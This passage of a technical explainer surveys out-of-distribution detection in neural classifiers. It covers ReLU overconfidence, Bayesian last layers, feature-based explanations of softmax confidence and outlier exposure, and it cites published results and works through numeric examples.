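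The density models made much less difference on ordinary outliers. Meinke and Hein trained their classifiers on a large collection of small web images as example outliers, and most of the improvement came from these images. For CIFAR-100, their method raised the AUROC from 78.8% to 94.2% against house numbers and from 78.6% to 80.2% against CIFAR-10. A network trained on the same outliers without the density models reached 93.5% and 81.6%.

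One can also fit a density model to the classifier's features. Natural Posterior Networks do this and treat the density of an input's features as the amount of evidence for a prediction. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to changes, relies on a theorem from earlier work on these networks. In the last region of a ray, ReLU features grow in proportion to α, so they move ever further from the features of the training data, and their density falls to zero. This growth makes the softmax overconfident, but it lowers the evidence for a prediction in a density model. The theorem assumes that the region's affine function has linearly independent rows and that the density doesn't change too abruptly.

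### A Bayesian last layer

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) keeps the trained network but treats its last-layer weights as uncertain. Many settings of these weights fit the training data almost equally well, but their predictions disagree more as the input moves away from that data. The method averages the predictions over a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights. The distribution's spread depends on how sharply the loss rises around those weights, which can be calculated without retraining.

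For two classes, the averaged confidence is roughly what an ordinary classifier would give with this logit difference:

z(x) = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is the feature vector, μ is the vector of average weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. The numerator is the original logit difference, and φᵀΣφ is its variance. Far from the training data, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to α, so z levels off.

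In the opening model, the weight on x is 2. If this weight has a variance of 1, the confidence is 0.84 at x = 1 and 0.95 at x = 5, and never exceeds 0.961. A variance of 100 lowers this ceiling to 0.58, but it also lowers the confidence at x = 1, where there is training data, to 0.58. Kristiadi and colleagues balance these effects by choosing a variance that gives high confidence on held-out ID data and low confidence on uniform noise, which serves as a simple kind of example outlier.

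The theorem covers only two classes, and its upper bound on confidence is below 1 but still above 0.5. For more classes there is only experimental evidence. The table gives the mean confidence and AUROC on noise images scaled by 2,000.

| Training data | Confidence, ordinary | AUROC, ordinary | Confidence, Bayesian | AUROC, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 9.6% |
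| SVHN | 98.7% | 11.9% | 27.5% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 10.9% | 17.4% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 2.8% | 5.9% | 99.9% |

The ordinary networks ranked the scaled noise above nearly all real test images, which is much worse than guessing. The Bayesian last layer almost completely corrected this on three of the datasets but barely helped on MNIST. A version that treats the weights of every layer as uncertain, which needs more computation, reached 97.3% on MNIST. On unscaled outliers the effect was small. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the outliers, the AUROC rose from 95.8% to 96.4%.

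In their follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) explain that some overconfidence remains because the variance of the logits grows with the square of the distance from the training data, so their standard deviation grows only in proportion to the logits themselves. They add a random function whose variance is negligible near the training data and grows with the cube of the distance. If the variance in the opening model were x³ instead of x², the confidence would be 0.80 at x = 5, 0.58 at x = 100 and 0.51 at x = 10,000. With the added function, the confidence tends to exactly 1/K for any number of classes K.

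### An extra class with squared features

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) gives the classifier an extra class for outliers. The logit of an ordinary extra class would grow at the same rate as the others, so it may not be the largest far from the training data. Rashid and colleagues therefore compute the extra logit from the squares of the features and allow only positive weights. If the features double, the ordinary logits roughly double, but the extra logit roughly quadruples. They prove that the confidence in an ordinary class can't tend to 1, and that in a ReLU network the extra class almost always has the highest probability far enough from the training data.

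The distance at which an extra class overtakes the others depends on the learned weights. Suppose the opening model has logits of 2x and 0, and an extra class has a logit of 0.01x² − 5. For positive x, the extra class overtakes the others only at about x = 202. At x = 100, the model still gives its ordinary label a probability of almost 1.

Rashid and colleagues tested their method on noise images scaled by 10,000. Its FPR95 was 0% for all five training sets, compared with 99.4% to 100% for an ordinary network's MSP. Training on example outliers without the extra class still gave an FPR95 of 99% or more on four of the five. Using the extra class without the squares did better on average, but the results varied widely between runs.

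On more realistic outliers, the squares made little difference. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the average FPR95 over six outlier sets was 51.1% for the ordinary network, 5.7% with a plain extra class and 6.0% with the squared version. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to the features caught all the scaled noise but had an FPR95 of 38.0% on the realistic sets. How well a method detects extremely distant inputs is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects ordinary outliers.

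### Normalisation layers

The theorem does not hold for networks with layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers. Layer normalisation rescales the activations for each input to a fixed average and spread. Activations that have grown a thousandfold come out at the same size as before, so the logits can't grow without limit. Rashid and colleagues add that batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, does not limit the logits in this way. It rescales activations by constants fixed during training, so an unusually large input stays large.

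Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. With a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the expected output stays within a finite bound for every input. Without one, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. In their experiments, small ReLU networks without the layer continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while those with it soon flattened out.

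The size of the bound depends on how training chooses the weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that, across all sets of weights that minimise the loss, the output can be arbitrarily large even with layer normalisation. Each network has its own bound but, as with classifiers F and G, a low loss isn't enough to constrain the output, because it doesn't limit how high that bound is.

Layer normalisation bounds the network's outputs, so its confidence can't keep approaching 1 as inputs move further from the training data. But normalisation doesn't push the class probabilities towards being equal, so the confidence can still be very high.

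*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a related result for tabular foundation models, which are transformers that label the rows of a new table from a few labelled examples. In an idealised one-layer model, all inputs far enough from the examples get the same prediction. The paper treats this as the limit of a trend, since real models have many layers and real shifts are milder. In that limit, a threshold on the MSP would either flag all the far-away inputs or accept them all, depending on how confident the shared prediction is.

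## Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs

The MSP usually detects unfamiliar inputs much better than chance. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports AUROCs from 75% to 99% across datasets and types of network, and reports that methods designed to measure uncertainty typically improve on this by only 1 to 5 points.

The training loss can't guarantee that confidence will fall on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which outliers are relevant. The MSP's success must therefore depend on regularities in trained networks and in the outliers that researchers usually test.

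### Feature length and direction

Pearce and colleagues start from the output layer. If we ignore the bias, a constant that the layer adds to each logit, the logit for class k is a product of three numbers:

zₖ = ‖φ‖ · ‖wₖ‖ · cos θₖ

Here ‖φ‖ is the length of the feature vector, ‖wₖ‖ is the length of the weight vector for class k, and θₖ is the angle between them. ‖φ‖ measures how strongly the features respond overall, and cos θₖ measures how closely their pattern matches that of the class's weights.

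The length of the feature vector acts like an inverse temperature. Halving it halves every logit, as setting T = 2 does, so the MSP falls whatever the vector's direction. The effect of direction depends on how the weight vectors are arranged.

In trained networks, the weight vectors tend to be about equally long and as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine between any two vectors is then −1/(K − 1), so three vectors point 120 degrees apart. Pearce and colleagues prove that this layout minimises a regularised cross-entropy under simplifying assumptions, such as balanced classes and Gaussian clusters of features. They found roughly this layout in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When there were many classes, the weight vectors of related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in slightly similar directions.

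The table shows what happens with three evenly spread weight vectors of length 1 when the features lie in the same plane.

| Feature length | Angle to nearest weight vector | Logits | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0° | 6.00, −3.00, −3.00 | 0.9998 |
| 3 | 0° | 3.00, −1.50, −1.50 | 0.978 |
| 6 | 45° | 4.24, 1.55, −5.80 | 0.936 |
| 3 | 45° | 2.12, 0.78, −2.90 | 0.789 |

The features can also point partly outside the plane that contains the class weight vectors. That part adds nothing to any logit, so the effect is the same as shortening the features. In a real network such as ResNet-18, the features have 512 dimensions, but the weight vectors of ten evenly spread classes span only nine. A random direction in the feature space has only about 13% of its length within those nine dimensions. Real features aren't random, but many more directions align poorly with the weight vectors than align well.

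### Freezing the output weights

If the weight vectors aren't evenly spread, a worse match can raise confidence. Suppose the weights for three classes are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The features (1, 0) match the third class exactly and give an MSP of 0.665. The features (0.9, −0.44) have almost the same length and match that class less closely, but the MSP rises to 0.70, mainly because the first class's logit drops.

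To test whether the layout matters in practice, Pearce and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on three of the MNIST digits, with the output weights fixed in one of several layouts. The outliers were images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

| Output weights | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | 99.5% | 0.011 | 98.6% |
| Evenly spread | 99.6% | 0.014 | 98.9% |
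| "Lopsided" | 99.2% | 0.079 | 73.6% |
| "Sandwich" | 99.5% | 0.360 | 71.6% |
| "Stack" | 99.3% | 0.276 | 69.5% |

Accuracy was nearly the same in every case, but AUROC was at least 25 points lower with the poor layouts. These figures are averages of three runs on one easy pair of datasets. The "stack" weights weren't strictly frozen, because training failed unless they changed gradually.

Unlike the classifiers F and G, these networks don't all have the same loss. Minimising the cross-entropy on digits favours the even layout, which also happens to help detect pictures of clothing as outliers. The training loss can therefore influence the scores of outliers even though it doesn't constrain them.

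### Filtering for familiar patterns

An even layout allows for regions of low confidence but doesn't explain why outliers fall in them. Pearce and colleagues attribute their position to filtering. Training makes the last hidden layer respond to whatever separates the training classes and discard most other information. A convolutional filter responds most strongly to image patches that match its weights. Unfamiliar images contain fewer matching patches, so their feature vectors tend to be shorter. The patches that do match seldom occur in the usual combinations, so the features also point further from every weight vector. Pearce and colleagues observed both effects in ResNet-18 networks trained on five datasets.

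In one experiment, researchers shrank the MNIST digits to 9×9 black-and-white pixels, which allows 2⁸¹ possible images, and trained a network on them. They then gave the network about 100 million random images and picked out the five it classified most confidently as each digit. These images were noisy, but all of them contained strokes that resembled the digit in question. The experiment shows that such strokes raise the network's confidence on noise, but it doesn't test detection, since it doesn't compare the noise with real digits.

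Deeper networks seem to be better at separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues varied the number of convolutional layers in networks trained on MNIST and tested against Fashion-MNIST, and vice versa. Accuracy levelled off quickly, but the AUROC kept improving with depth. They suggest that later filters in a deep network cover a larger part of the image, so an unfamiliar input is less likely to match them by chance.

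### Where the remaining errors come from

The MSP still makes many mistakes, and Pearce and colleagues tried to separate their causes. The softmax may saturate, so many inputs get a confidence of exactly 1 and can't be ranked. Outliers may fall in regions of even higher confidence than the training data. Ambiguous training images may rightly get low confidence, which makes outliers look familiar by comparison. Finally, an outlier may have the same features as a training image, a problem called feature overlap that no score computed from the features can correct.

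Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on five datasets, using the other four as outliers each time. They compared negative entropy with a mixture of Gaussians that estimates the density of the training features. When the mixture did better, they attributed the difference to softmax extrapolation and ambiguous training data together. They attributed all of the mixture's errors to feature overlap. Dividing the logits by ten to prevent saturation made no difference in these networks.

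| Training data | AUROC, negative entropy | AUROC, feature density | Points lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

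(Some copies of the paper print 0.7 for the CIFAR-10 overlap and name saturation as the main cause, but the other figures contradict both.)

Feature overlap accounted for an average loss of 7.4 points, and the other two causes for 4.2. The split depends on how well the mixture fits, because any error in the density estimate counts as overlap. Pearce and colleagues tuned the mixture extensively, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so they had to estimate the shape of each of the 100 Gaussians in 512 dimensions from about that many images. Some of the 17.5 points may therefore reflect a poor fit.

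"Extrapolation" here refers only to what the softmax does with unusual features, which is a narrower meaning than in the support argument. But the loss doesn't constrain which features an outlier gets either, so feature overlap is also a result of extrapolation, in an earlier part of the network. The breakdown suggests that the problem lies more in the features than in the softmax, which is a disadvantage for any score that uses only the logits.

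In one example of overlap, a network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, consistently gave MNIST digits the features of ankle boots and labelled them as boots with high confidence. With a different choice of three classes, digits produced weaker or more unusual features, so a single training class can determine whether a set of outliers is easy to detect.

Overlap almost disappeared when Pearce and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on smaller datasets. The mean AUROC of the MSP was 99.0%, but the outliers were very different from the training data. For example, a classifier of satellite images was tested on flowers.

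### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more general pattern. As inputs become more OOD, a network's outputs often approach a constant close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. They call this best guess the optimal constant solution.

With cross-entropy, the best constant prediction is the share of each class in the training data. For ten equally common classes, that is 10% each, which gives the lowest possible MSP. Reverting to this prediction is less helpful for detection when the classes are unbalanced. If 99% of the training images show healthy skin, a network that reverts to the class shares will classify an unfamiliar image as healthy with 99% confidence.

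Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The shifted inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet classes, skin lesions from patients in other countries, and product reviews by other customers. They measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to distinguish the shifted data from the training data. They also measured how far the original network's outputs were from the best constant guess. The larger the shift, the closer the outputs tended to be to that guess.

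Nearly all of these are covariate shifts, so they are weaker evidence about new classes. In the test on product reviews, Kang and colleagues also kept only the shifted reviews that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice probably exaggerates the drift.

The proposed explanation is that the signal from an OOD input weakens as it passes through the network, until the biases, the constants that each layer adds, dominate the output. On training data, the activations lie mostly in the few directions to which the next layer's weights respond. The activations for OOD inputs lie more outside those directions, so less of the signal gets through, and this weakening accumulates over the later layers.

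For example, suppose 70% of the training images show cats and 30% show dogs. With no contribution from the features, a bias of 0.85 in favour of cats gives probabilities of 0.70 for cat and 0.30 for dog. If a clear picture of a cat adds 5 to the cat logit's lead over the dog logit, the confidence is 0.997. With only a fifth of that signal, it is 0.86, and with no signal it is 0.70.

Kang and colleagues checked both parts of this explanation. They found that in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the signal in the later layers weakened as they rotated the images further or added more noise. They also calculated the output that one of the last layers would produce from a signal of zero, and it was close to the best constant guess. The signal weakened similarly in a larger ImageNet network, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

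Kang and colleagues also give a theoretical analysis of a much simpler setting. They study two-class ReLU networks with no biases, except for a last-layer bias in one result. Inputs have length at most 1, and training uses gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In very deep and wide networks of this kind, each layer's weights come to respond mainly to a single direction. If an input's activations have almost no component along that direction in some layer, the final output must be small. They don't prove that OOD inputs have such a small component, but they expect it because training never optimises the network for those inputs.

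The bias in the last layer depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary (those with the smallest margin). The bias approximates the best constant guess if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. For adversarially altered MNIST digits, the outputs were further from the constant than for ordinary digits, and the activations grew instead of shrinking. In a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, blurring moved the outputs towards the constant, but speckled noise raised the predicted ages and moved them away from it. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treats uneven texture as wrinkles. They acknowledge that they can't yet say when the drift towards the constant will occur.

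Because the best constant guess depends on the loss, designers can choose what a network falls back on. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same CIFAR-10 class earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the inputs became more unusual, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained. But the ordinary classifiers had no confidence threshold, so this doesn't show that predicting rewards works better than thresholding the MSP.

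### Missing features and new ones

According to the familiarity hypothesis, detectors based on a classifier's logits work mainly by picking up the absence of familiar features, rather than the presence of new ones. On this account, unfamiliar inputs get low scores because they activate fewer features. For example, a picture of an aeroplane gets a low score from a cat-dog classifier because it has no fur or ears, and its wings contribute little to the score.

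The feature counts fit this account. In a network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes had an average of about ten features with activations above 1, compared with about six for images from the other four classes.

A more direct test used PASCAL VOC photographs of eight known classes and seven new ones. The researchers blurred the main object but not the background to find which features respond to the object. For each photograph of a new class, they then calculated how much each kind of feature lowered the maximum logit, compared with a typical photograph of the predicted class. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, features that normally respond to the object and support the predicted class lowered that logit by 6.2, while all other object-related features together lowered it by 1.3. Across the 857 photographs of new classes, the first kind of feature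 accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum logit.

The hypothesis predicts that hiding a familiar object will cause false alarms. Blurring the objects in photographs of known classes reduced the AUROC of the maximum logit from 67% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

This explanation also predicts that a detector will miss a new object when the picture also contains a familiar one. If a cat is sitting beside a robot vacuum cleaner, the cat activates all the usual features and the maximum logit stays high, so the vacuum cleaner goes undetected, however strange it is. One remedy is to locate the objects first and score each separately.

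New classes that share many features with known ones should also be hard to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) describes a "familiarity trap" in which classifiers tend to mistake new classes for very similar known ones with high confidence.

Training on more classes should improve detection, because the network learns more features that an unfamiliar input can lack. In a test with ten known and ten new CIFAR-100 classes, adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. The score was the maximum logit over only the ten known classes, so the gain came from better features.

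The results for detectors based on feature distances are harder to reconcile. With six known and four new CIFAR-10 classes, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 88.3%. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features are from the nearest class average after allowing for their normal variation, had an AUROC of 59.7%. In the breakdown by Pearce and colleagues, by contrast, a density model of the features did better than the softmax. The two comparisons used different density models, and the outliers were new classes from the same dataset in the first and entirely different datasets in the second. The split between extrapolation and feature overlap may therefore not apply to new classes.

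### Evidence that the logits discard

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes the attenuation hypothesis to explain why logits would reflect only familiar features. According to this hypothesis, training gives each class small weights on the features that matter mostly for other classes. These small weights help classification, but they also hide activations that would look out of place for the predicted class.

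Suppose the weights for "cat" are 2, 1 and 0, and a typical cat has the features 3, 2 and 0, giving a cat logit of 8. An unfamiliar object with the features 3, 2 and 5 also gets a cat logit of 8, because the third feature has a weight of zero. If no other class gets a higher logit, the maximum logit can't distinguish the two inputs.

COSTARR uses both the features and their products with the predicted class's weights. It joins the two lists into one vector and calculates the cosine between this vector and the average training vector for that class. It rescales the cosine to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the normalised maximum logit. In the example, the cosine is 1 for the typical cat and 0.82 for the unfamiliar object.

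Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five ImageNet networks with four sets of outliers. They chose the threshold on separate data that included other outliers, then measured how often a system labelled a known image correctly or rejected an unknown one. COSTARR did best in all 20 combinations. On NINCO, an outlier set whose creators checked it for ImageNet classes, COSTARR scored 69.3% with a ResNet-50, compared with 67.5% for the MSP and 64.1% for the maximum logit. With Hiera-H, a large transformer, the figures were 78.8%, 74.4% and 72.3%.

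These gains may not all come from recovering hidden features. Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested the two halves of the vector, the original features and the weighted products, separately, using a related measure that covers every threshold. On NINCO with the ResNet-50, the features scored 68.1% and the products only 36.5%, which fits the hypothesis. With Hiera-H, however, the products scored 80.7%, almost the same as the features (80.9%) and far above the maximum logit (70.6%). The products contain the same attenuated values that make up the logit, so much of the improvement in that network probably comes from comparing their pattern with the class average.

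Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to measure novelty in the input itself. They use a type of network whose calculation for any given input reduces to a single set of weights. If those weights match the input poorly, the network has left much of the input unexplained, and the detector treats this as a sign of novelty. Adding this measure to a familiarity score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks. The overall gain was smaller, with an average AUROC of 94.6% over eight datasets, against 93.9% for the best earlier method.

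### When unfamiliar features are longer

Outliers often have shorter features, but not always. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that published results conflict on whether unknown images have longer or shorter features than known ones, and that feature lengths also vary between classes.

PostMax, an earlier detector, relies on unknown images having longer feature vectors. It divides the maximum logit by the length of the feature vector, then converts the result to a probability. In tests by Rabinowitz and colleagues, PostMax beat the maximum logit on all four sets of outliers with each of the four more recent networks. With the ResNet-50, it scored lower on NINCO, at 62.3% against 64.1% for the maximum logit.

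Ignoring the bias, dividing a logit by the length of the feature vector leaves the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. PostMax's success therefore suggests that the feature vector's direction can separate known from unknown images even when its length is misleading.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the drift towards a constant, because Kang and colleagues measured the signal after multiplying the activations by the next layer's weights. Long features can still produce a weak signal if they point away from those weights. But a detector that treats short features as a sign of novelty may work in one network and fail in another.

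### Enlarging an input and replacing its content

These results are consistent with the theorem that a ReLU network's confidence almost always approaches 1 as an input moves further along a ray, because the inputs leave the training data in different ways. Multiplying an image's pixel values by ten moves it along a ray without changing its pattern. In a ReLU network without biases, the features become ten times longer and keep their direction, so the confidence rises. Replacing a cat with an aeroplane changes the pattern, which usually turns the features away from the weights and often shortens them.

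Both effects can occur with the same image. In the earlier three-class example, features with a length of 3 at an angle of 45 degrees gave an MSP of 0.789. Multiplying the input by ten raises the feature length to 30 and the MSP to more than 0.99999. Kang and colleagues' theoretical result does not cover this case because it applies only to inputs of limited length.

Pearce and colleagues argue that the usual two-dimensional plots of a classifier's confidence are misleading, because a network with only two input values has little to filter and many of the distant points are scaled-up versions of training points. Scaling up an image of a digit can make its pixels unusually bright, but it isn't obvious that a detector should reject the image, since it still shows the same digit.

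But replacing the content doesn't always lower the confidence. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested produced high confidence scores on nearly all of their clipped noise images.

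## Outlier exposure

Ordinary training doesn't teach a cat-dog classifier to make uncertain predictions for an aeroplane. Outlier exposure (OE) also trains the classifier on examples of outliers, with a loss on them that is lowest when it gives every class the same probability. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) showed that this can improve detection even of outliers that look nothing like those used in training.

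### The objective

OE adds a second term to the cross-entropy:

L = E_in[−log q(y|x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log q(k|x)]

Here E_in averages over labelled ID examples, E_out averages over unlabelled outliers, q(k|x) is the classifier's probability for class k, and λ sets the weight on outliers. The second term is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the K classes and the classifier's output. With ten classes and λ = 1, an outlier's loss is 2.30 if the output is uniform, and 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the other nine get 1% each.

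After training, the detector thresholds the MSP as before, so OE adds no computation when the classifier is in use.

### What the loss now determines

Write p_in(x) and p_out(x) for the densities of an input under the training distribution and the outlier distribution. The contribution of a single input x to the loss is:

−Σₖ [p_in(x) p(k|x) + λ p_out(x)/K] log q(k|x)

This has the form of an ordinary cross-entropy, with the bracket in place of the true share of each class. As with the blurry photographs of cats and dogs, the loss is lowest when the output matches those shares. Dividing each bracket by the total over all classes gives:

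q(y|x) = [p_in(x) p(y|x) + λ p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result when λ equals the ratio of outliers to ID inputs. Meinke and Hein built this formula into their classifier with explicit density models. An ordinary network trained with OE has to learn the formula from examples, so their guarantee far from the data doesn't apply to it.

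Now let r be the density ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), and let m be the largest of the true class probabilities p(y|x). The ideal MSP is:

MSP = (m + λr/K) / (1 + λr)

For ten classes, λ = 1 and m = 0.98, the table shows how the MSP falls as the input becomes more typical of the outliers.

| Density ratio r | MSP |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.971 |
| 1 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.276 |
| 100 | 0.109 |

Without OE, the ideal MSP would be 0.98 in every row, because p(y|x) doesn't depend on how common the input is. With OE, the MSP still depends on m. A familiar picture that is hard to label, with m = 0.3 and r = 0.01, gets 0.298. This is barely above the 0.276 for a clear-looking input that is four times as common among the outliers as in the in-distribution data.

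The formula has a value wherever at least one of the two densities is positive. Classifiers F and G had the same loss on the inputs 0 and 1 but gave different outputs at 0.5. If 0.5 becomes a training outlier, F's loss on it is 0.69 and G's is 5.00, so F now has the lower training loss. Training still doesn't determine the output at 0.25. Adding any multiple of x(x − 0.5)(x − 1) to F's lead leaves its outputs at 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged, but it can move the MSP at 0.25 from 0.993 to any value between 0.5 and 1.

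OE therefore defines the conditional distribution wherever the outlier set has examples, but the network still extrapolates everywhere else. Only experiments can show whether it detects kinds of outlier missing from that set.

### The 2018 experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers with the OE loss, usually for ten more passes through the data for images and two for text. They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. To choose these values without looking at the test outliers, they made artificial outliers, for example by cutting a training image into 16 patches and shuffling them.

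The training outliers came from three large collections: 80 Million Tiny Images (small pictures from the web), ImageNet-22K (photographs in about 22,000 classes), and WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles). The table gives the AUROC of the MSP before and after fine-tuning, averaged over eight to ten sets of test outliers.

| Training data | Training outliers | MSP | MSP with OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
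| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 newsgroups | WikiText-2 | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Questions by type | WikiText-2 | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews | WikiText-2 | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Some of the gains were on test outliers unlike any of the outliers used in training. The house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers, yet its AUROC on icons and emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%.

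The gains on some near-OOD inputs were much smaller than the averages. The CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC against CIFAR-10 rose from 75.4% to 75.7%, and the scene classifier's AUROC against 69 new scene categories rose from 61.5% to 63.1%. ImageNet-22K mostly contains images of objects, so the network may have learned little from it about unfamiliar scenes.

OE trains the whole output towards a uniform distribution, but the MSP uses only the largest probability, so a score that uses the whole output can work better. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the MSP with the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the output, the average AUROC of their OE-trained Tiny ImageNet classifier rose from 92.2% to 95.5%. Its AUROC against Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

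Outlier exposure can also help density models. PixelCNN++, a density model trained on CIFAR-10, gave images of house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of only 15.8%. Fine-tuning it to keep the densities of outliers well below those of in-distribution images raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

### Choosing the outliers

The variety of the training outliers seems to matter more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. The area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes barely helped. Cutting 80 Million Tiny Images down to 50,000 images made a negligible difference.

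Training with artificial outliers worked less well than training with real ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and was no better at detecting anything else. They also tested a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 88.1% for the plain MSP, 89.6% after training with the GAN and 97.2% after further fine-tuning with real outliers.

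Any easy cue that separates the outliers from the training data can make the method fail, because the network can reach a low loss by learning that cue alone. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that resizing the two sets of images with different software settings can create such a cue. The network then separates the two sets perfectly but learns nothing that carries over to other outliers. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues got much better results on text after processing the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the training data.

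Outliers can also resemble the test data so closely that the test becomes too easy. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, which Hendrycks and colleagues used as the outlier set. They removed the CIFAR pictures from it, but similar pictures of the same objects may have remained. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared this set with OpenImages, a separate collection of about nine million photographs. The table gives the AUROC of CIFAR-10 classifiers against CIFAR-100.

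| Training outliers | Ordinary classifier | With OE |
|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 87.8% | 94.8% |
| OpenImages | 89.6% | 90.0% |

The ordinary classifiers differ because the second experiment used stronger data augmentation. Even so, nearly all the improvement on this near-OOD test disappeared when the outliers came from another source. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images, so anyone training a new detector needs a substitute.

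At the opposite extreme, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with only house numbers as outliers. It detected other house numbers with an AUROC of 100%, but its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 88.3%, compared with 87.8% for an ordinary classifier. The loss had constrained the classifier's output on house numbers but had little effect on its output for other outliers.

### A discriminator and a background class

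A more direct approach is to train a network to tell ID inputs from outliers. With cross-entropy, the ideal output of such a binary discriminator is the probability that an input is ID:

d(x) = 1 / (1 + λr)

As before, r is the density ratio, and λ is now the ratio of outliers to ID inputs in training. One can also give the classifier an extra "background" class for the outliers. The classifier's ideal output is then d(x)p(y|x) for each known class and 1 − d(x) for the background.

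Rearranging OE's ideal output gives d(x)p(y|x) + (1 − d(x))/K. OE therefore splits the probability that a background class would receive equally among the K known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the scores of all three methods estimate different combinations of the same two quantities, d(x) and p(y|x).

The table compares the scores for ten classes and λ = 1. The clear picture has m = 0.98 and r = 0.01, the ambiguous one has m = 0.1 and r = 0.01, and the outlier has m = 0.98 and r = 100.

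| Score | Formula | Clear ID picture | Ambiguous ID picture | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | d | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Background class, largest known class | d·m | 0.970 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| MSP with OE | d·m + (1 − d)/K | 0.971 | 0.100 | 0.109 |

OE ranks an ambiguous in-distribution picture below an outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the correct output for a photograph of that side is an even split across the countries. If poker chips are the outliers, OE trains the network to give them an even split too. No threshold on its MSP can then separate the chips from these coins, although a discriminator or a background class can.

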